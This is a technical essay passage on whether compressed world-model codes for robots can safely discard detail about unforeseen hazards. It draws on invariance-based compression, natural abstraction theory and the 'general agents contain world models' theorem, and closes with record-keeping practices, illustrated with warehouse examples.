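Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, asked how many bits a code needs if it must serve many future tasks, including some that nobody has thought of. Designers do not list the tasks. They state which inputs count as equivalent, for example all rotated copies of the same picture. The theory then covers every target Y that has the same probabilities for equivalent inputs:

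x ~ x′ implies p(Y|x) = p(Y|x′)

Let M(X) be a function that gives two inputs the same value exactly when they are equivalent. For points rotated about a centre, M could be the distance from the centre. Predicting M(X) is itself one of the covered tasks, and it is the hardest, because no covered task depends on anything else about the input. Dubois and colleagues proved that if designers accept an increase of up to δ bits in the average log loss on each covered task, the smallest sufficient code has

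Rate(δ) = H(M(X)) − δ

bits, or zero if δ is larger than H(M(X)). With δ = 0, the code takes H(M(X)) bits and loses nothing on any covered task.

For example, a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses takes 1,000 bits. If no future question depends on the order of the tosses, the number of heads is enough, and storing it takes about 6 bits. The hidden label that No Free Generalization guarantees must then depend on the order. Designers can therefore protect against a hazard they have not foreseen if they are right about what it does not depend on.

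The savings can be large in practice. Dubois and colleagues took CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, and compressed its codes further. Roughly, two images count as equivalent if they could have the same caption. For ImageNet photographs, the average code took about 1,350 bits, compared with 1.49 million for a JPEG file. A classifier using the codes was right 76.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.1 per cent for a strong network using the full images.

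The further compression reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points on seven of eight image collections. On the eighth, images of biological tissue, accuracy fell from 84.5 to 80.9 per cent. The researchers had trained the compression step on everyday photographs, which may explain the larger drop. They also looked for images that shared a code but had different labels, and concluded that the codes had lost nothing these tasks needed. But two images will rarely share a code of more than 1,000 bits, so this check could easily miss a loss.

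The guarantee fails when a hazard depends on the transformation. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so designers of image systems often treat mirror images as equivalent. In most people the heart lies towards the left of the chest, but a few people's organs are mirrored. An encoder that ignores mirroring could give such a patient's X-ray the same code as a normal one, and a surgeon who relied on the code might operate on the wrong side. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem never covered the task of identifying which side the heart is on.

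Ignoring orientation would also save very little here. The saving from an invariance is H(X|M(X)), the uncertainty about the input that remains once its equivalence class is known. If one patient in 10,000 has reversed organs and every X-ray is otherwise the right way round, the saving is about 0.0015 bits per image. Designers can calculate this figure without knowing of any hazard and can drop an invariance that saves so little.

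A stronger invariance may still be tempting because it saves more bits. Dubois and colleagues compressed handwritten digits under three sets of transformations, none of which changed which digit the image showed. The codes took 185.3, 79.0 and 5.7 bits. The smallest code came from the strongest transformation, which replaced an image with another image of the same digit, so it had little room for anything else, such as the writer's style. That code looks best if the evaluation only tests digit identification.

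Designers also need to choose the tolerance δ carefully, because it limits an average. In the warehouse example, the picture of the cable carried 0.0052 bits of information about fire. A tolerance of 0.01 bits would allow the code to drop all of it, even if the designers had stated every symmetry correctly.

### Detail that fades with distance

John Wentworth, who studies how people and machines form concepts, gives a more general reason to think most detail is safe to ignore. His natural abstraction hypothesis, described in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away in space or time has far fewer dimensions than the system itself, and that many kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same summaries. If the hypothesis is right, an encoder could keep these summaries and lose only details whose effects stay local.

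Part of the support comes from the telephone theorem, which takes its name from the game in which players whisper a message along a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on the later versions, each depending only on the one before. By the data processing inequality, the information I(M₀;Mₙ) can never rise as n grows. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must settle at some limit. Once it has almost stopped falling, each version passes on nearly everything it still carries about the original. In the limit, this requires some feature of one version to match a feature of the next:

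fₙ(Mₙ) ≈ fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

In a closed box of gas, for example, collisions soon scramble the positions of the molecules, but the total energy stays the same. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) formally proved the theorem and criticised the wider programme.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replaced the long chain with two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A natural latent Λ is a quantity that meets two conditions:

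- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.
- Redundancy: either part alone determines Λ, so H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. Any moderately large region of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one region add almost no information about a distant one.

Mediation is the condition that matters for safety. If X₁ is the scene in front of a robot and X₂ is everything the designers care about, an encoder that keeps Λ loses none of the scene's information about X₂. Redundancy explains why different learners should agree. Suppose another model uses a quantity S that also makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Since Λ is a function of X₁ and also of X₂, it must be independent of itself given S. This is possible only if Λ does not vary once S is fixed, so S determines Λ. Every model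 that fully explains the link between X₁ and X₂ therefore contains the natural latent.

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version of their theorem. In their example, a coin of unknown bias is tossed 1,000 times, and then another 1,000. The second batch almost always shows whether most of the first batch were heads, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether most of the first batch were heads.

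Approximate results of this kind are easy to get wrong. In October 2025, Lorell reported in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had found an error in a related result he and Wentworth had published about two months earlier. His new proof uses a different measure of approximation.

#### A hairline crack

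Suppose one storage rack in a thousand has a hairline crack in a beam. Half the cracked racks collapse within a month, and uncracked racks never do. Let X₁ be whether the beam has a crack today, and X₂ whether the rack has collapsed a month later.

The crack affects the future, so mediation requires Λ to record it. But a standing rack might have been cracked or sound, so X₂ does not determine whether there was a crack. Redundancy therefore fails, and no exact natural latent exists for this pair.

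The approximate version gives a worse answer. A summary that always has the same value meets the redundancy condition perfectly, because its value can be known without any data. It violates mediation only by the information the crack provides about the collapse, which is 0.0052 bits, as for the frayed cable. It is therefore a natural latent to within 0.0052 bits, although it gives no warning.

A larger crack might change how the whole beam vibrates, so sensors in several places could detect it. A collapse leaves evidence all over the warehouse, but that evidence comes too late to serve as a warning. Early signs of harm often exist in only one place, and a theory built around information recorded in many places is badly suited to finding them.

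Chan and colleagues object more generally that the telephone theorem concerns an infinite limit, while most useful concepts apply at moderate distances. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. A worker under a cracked beam is also close to the hazard, and the theorem does not restrict which details matter at that distance.

#### A password

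A random twelve-character password drawn from 64 symbols contains 72 bits. Suppose it is written on a note beside a door and stored in the lock's memory. Each copy determines the other, so the password is a natural latent for the pair. The theory correctly implies that small marks on paper can matter months later and far away, since they may determine who can enter the building.

This is a problem for the claim that such summaries are small. The password would take up more than half of a 128-bit code like the one from the 8-token encoder, and an encoder that discards fine texture would probably lose it. Chan and colleagues note that none of the theorems shows that the information relevant at a distance is low-dimensional. Only observation can settle whether it usually is.

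The lock might instead store a scrambled version of the password, computed by a function that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. If no two passwords give the same result, the natural latent conditions treat the scrambled version as equivalent to the password. Chan and colleagues point out that these conditions, like mutual information, don't account for how hard a code is to read.

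#### A chaotic system

Chaos seems to provide the best support for ignoring detail because it makes fine detail useless for long-range prediction, but that detail still affects what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes sensitive dependence, in which the smallest change to a system can lead to a very large difference in its behaviour. A tiny difference in a swinging load's position may decide where the load ends up, even if nobody could have predicted the result.

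How much an encoder loses depends on how far ahead it has to predict. Suppose a load swings wildly from a crane, and uncertainty about its position grows tenfold every second. If a prediction is useful until the uncertainty reaches 10 centimetres, a code accurate to one millimetre gives two seconds of warning, and one accurate to a micrometre gives five. Rounding to the nearest millimetre therefore shortens the warning by three seconds, which might be enough time for someone to step aside. For forecasts a minute ahead, both codes are useless, so the rounding does no harm.

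The load's total energy stays predictable for much longer, because it changes slowly when friction is small. It also limits how hard the load can hit anything, so a code that keeps only the energy can be used to warn that the load is dangerous, but not to predict whom it will hit.

### Competence at many goals

A robot with one narrow task can ignore most of its surroundings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that models may represent different parts of the world, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. An agent with many goals should have more uses for detail, so there may be fewer differences it can safely ignore.

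Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this claim. They consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem has these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
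- The agent can observe the full state.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues showed how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

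|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Their method gives the agent choices between two incompatible goals. For example, one goal might require an action to produce a certain result at most 30 times in 100 attempts, and the other more than 30 times. A competent agent must usually pursue the likelier goal, so its choice is evidence about the probability of that result. Varying the threshold until the choice switches narrows the estimate.

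The theorem limits what information an encoder can discard. If a goal requires different actions in two states, an agent that succeeds at it must encode those states differently.

The theorem is not useful for agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can choose optimally for every goal that concerns only the next step without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities. How much an agent's behaviour reveals therefore depends on the number of steps in its goals as well as the number of goals.

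#### Rare events

The guarantee is weak for rare events, even if the agent is perfect and δ is zero:

| True probability of the transition | Largest error with 101 sub-goals | Sub-goals needed for an error no larger than the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 199 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0032 | 3,999 |

The last row has the same probability as a fire in the warehouse example. With 101 sub-goals, the permitted error is more than six times that probability, so a model in which fires never happen still satisfies the guarantee. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited goals, or one that sometimes fails, may not need to learn some unlikely transitions.

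The agent's success rate shows why. Suppose each step carries a 0.0005 chance of a fire that the best possible agent would have prevented. An agent that ignores the danger still completes a one-step task 99.95 per cent of the time, but it completes a 4,000-step task only about 14 per cent of the time. Long tasks therefore expose this kind of ignorance, but only if someone trains or tests the agent on tasks that long with the hazard present.

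The researchers also tested agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered a model with a low average error. This suggests the result is fairly robust, but the average error can be low even when the relative error for a rare transition is large.

#### Variables that no goal mentions

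The theorem's goals can refer to any state. If the state includes a cable's condition, some goals concern frayed cables, and the agent has to be competent at those too. Real training goals refer to fewer things. A warehouse robot might learn to deliver any pallet to any shelf in any order without ever receiving a goal about cables.

The limit is then the same as for a code trained to predict reward. Broad goals can protect against an unforeseen hazard only if it interferes with something the goals cover, as when a burning cable blocks an aisle. Millions more goals about pallets would not help with a hazard that injures people without delaying deliveries.

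The requirement that every state be reachable from every other is also a problem, because serious harm is often permanent. The theorem excludes environments where a warehouse can burn down or a worker can die, since no sequence of actions can undo either. It also requires full observation, and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn about hidden variables. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), takes up that case.

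Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work to conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. If an electrician connects the dead cables from the earlier example, the robot's competence before the change gives no assurance that its code distinguishes frayed cables from sound ones.

### Keeping the record

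The information an encoder discards is permanently lost only if nobody keeps the input. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method irrecoverably discards information, which becomes a problem if the tasks change. For instance, a code based on captions may not contain enough detail to outline each object in an image. One solution they suggest is to keep a copy of the original, which engineers could later encode again for a new purpose.

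#### The cost of storage and delay

The main drawback of keeping the images is the storage they need. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits, more than 9,000 times as much as a 128-bit code. At ten frames a second, one camera produces about 130 gigabytes of images a day, compared with 14 megabytes of codes. Over a year, that is about 47 terabytes of images and 5 gigabytes of codes. Ordinary video compression would make the archive far smaller, but it might also blur details such as the loose strands of a frayed cable. Self-driving cars produce much more data, about a terabyte an hour according to the estimate used by Dubois and colleagues.

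Dubois and colleagues report that their compressor handles 200 images a second. At that speed, one machine would need 72 minutes to re-encode a day of archived frames from the warehouse camera and about 18 days to re-encode a year. More machines would shorten the wait, but engineers would first have to work out what to look for and train a new encoder.

#### Codes in stages

Successive refinement is a compromise between a small code and a full record. *Successive Refinement for Lossy Compression of Individual Sequences* (2025) describes it as reconstructing a source in several stages. A first set of bits gives a rough version, and later sets add detail. The robot could plan with the first set and keep the rest in cheaper, slower storage.

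For some sources, a description can be split into stages without wasting bits. For long blocks of Gaussian measurements with variance 1, the best code with R bits per measurement leaves a mean squared error of 2^(−2R). One bit per measurement therefore leaves an error of 1/4. Adding two more bits per measurement in a second stage reduces the error by a factor of 16, to 1/64, the same error as the best single code with three bits per measurement.

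In 1991, William Equitz and Thomas Cover found the general condition for refining a rough description without using extra bits. According to *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017), it must be possible to choose rough and fine reconstructions that are each as good as any code of their size allows, with the rough one adding no information about the source for someone who already has the fine one. The same paper notes that this is always possible under log loss for sources that produce independent symbols from a finite or countable set. *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding* (2023) adds the Laplace distribution with absolute error to the cases that meet the condition. *Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* (2015) reports that symmetric mixtures of Gaussians under squared error do not meet it.

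These results assume independent measurements, so they apply only loosely to video. They also do not reduce total storage. A detail can be recovered later only if enough bits were stored to describe it, whether in one stage or several. If the stages reduce the average error in brightness, the loose strands may appear only in the last stage.

#### The first accident and the second

An archive cannot prevent an accident if nobody reads it. Suppose a camera records a frayed cable for a month before the cable starts a fire. The robot's code omits the fraying, and nobody checks the footage because nobody considers cables a danger. After the fire, investigators find the frayed cable in the recordings, and engineers train a new encoder that keeps this detail, which can help prevent a second fire.

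The old footage also provides better evidence than the fire alone, which is one example. Investigators can search it for other frayed cables, including those that never burned, and estimate how dangerous fraying is. If they had only the old codes, which contain no trace of fraying, they would have to collect new recordings and might wait years for enough cases.

Staged codes do not remove the delay before the first accident. An alarm that reads only the rough code cannot detect what that code omits, so it cannot prompt a robot to retrieve the finer bits that would show the missing detail. A schedule that does not depend on the alarm works better. If engineers examine one frame in a hundred at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a sign that stays visible for 300 frames at least once, but only a 1 per cent chance of seeing a spark that appears in a single frame. Whoever examines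 the frame must also recognise the danger, as must a second detector that reads the full image.

Many firms would delete old footage to save money, and choosing how long to keep it involves guessing about unknown hazards. If a firm keeps 30 days of video and the fraying was last visible three months before the fire, the recording is gone. An archive is also of little use if the first accident is a disaster too severe to accept even once.

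### What engineers can check before they know the hazard

Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that the assumptions behind a safety claim often lie outside the world model. To check a symmetry, engineers can apply the stated transformation to their recordings and see whether the code changes. They can also make other small changes to look for unintended invariances. But no test of the encoder can show that every hazard respects the symmetry, because that assumption is about the world outside the model.

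Physics can sometimes support that assumption. The laws of mechanics are the same everywhere in the warehouse, so moving a whole scene, with everything that could affect it, should not change what happens. Turning part of the scene on its side could change what happens, because gravity has a direction and a tipped drum may leak. An engineer can reach both conclusions without having a particular accident in mind.

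Claims about fading detail are harder to check. With enough recordings, researchers can estimate how much one part of a scene reveals about another, given a proposed summary. The estimate is an average that covers only recorded events, and it depends on how the researchers divide the scene. Chan and colleagues give the example of two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative, so each position reveals something about the other. Describing the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them can remove this shared information.

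Engineers can measure a robot's success at many long goals and list the variables those goals depend on. They can also tell in advance that some conditions of the many-goals theorem fail, because fires and injuries are irreversible. Good results on the tested goals would still make it less likely that the compressed code omits something with a large effect on them.

A stored record is the easiest to check, because its main requirements do not depend on the hazard. A firm can rehearse an investigation before anything goes wrong. One team chooses a date within the storage period and a visible detail that the current code omits. Another team retrieves the footage from that date, trains an encoder to keep the detail and measures how long the work takes.
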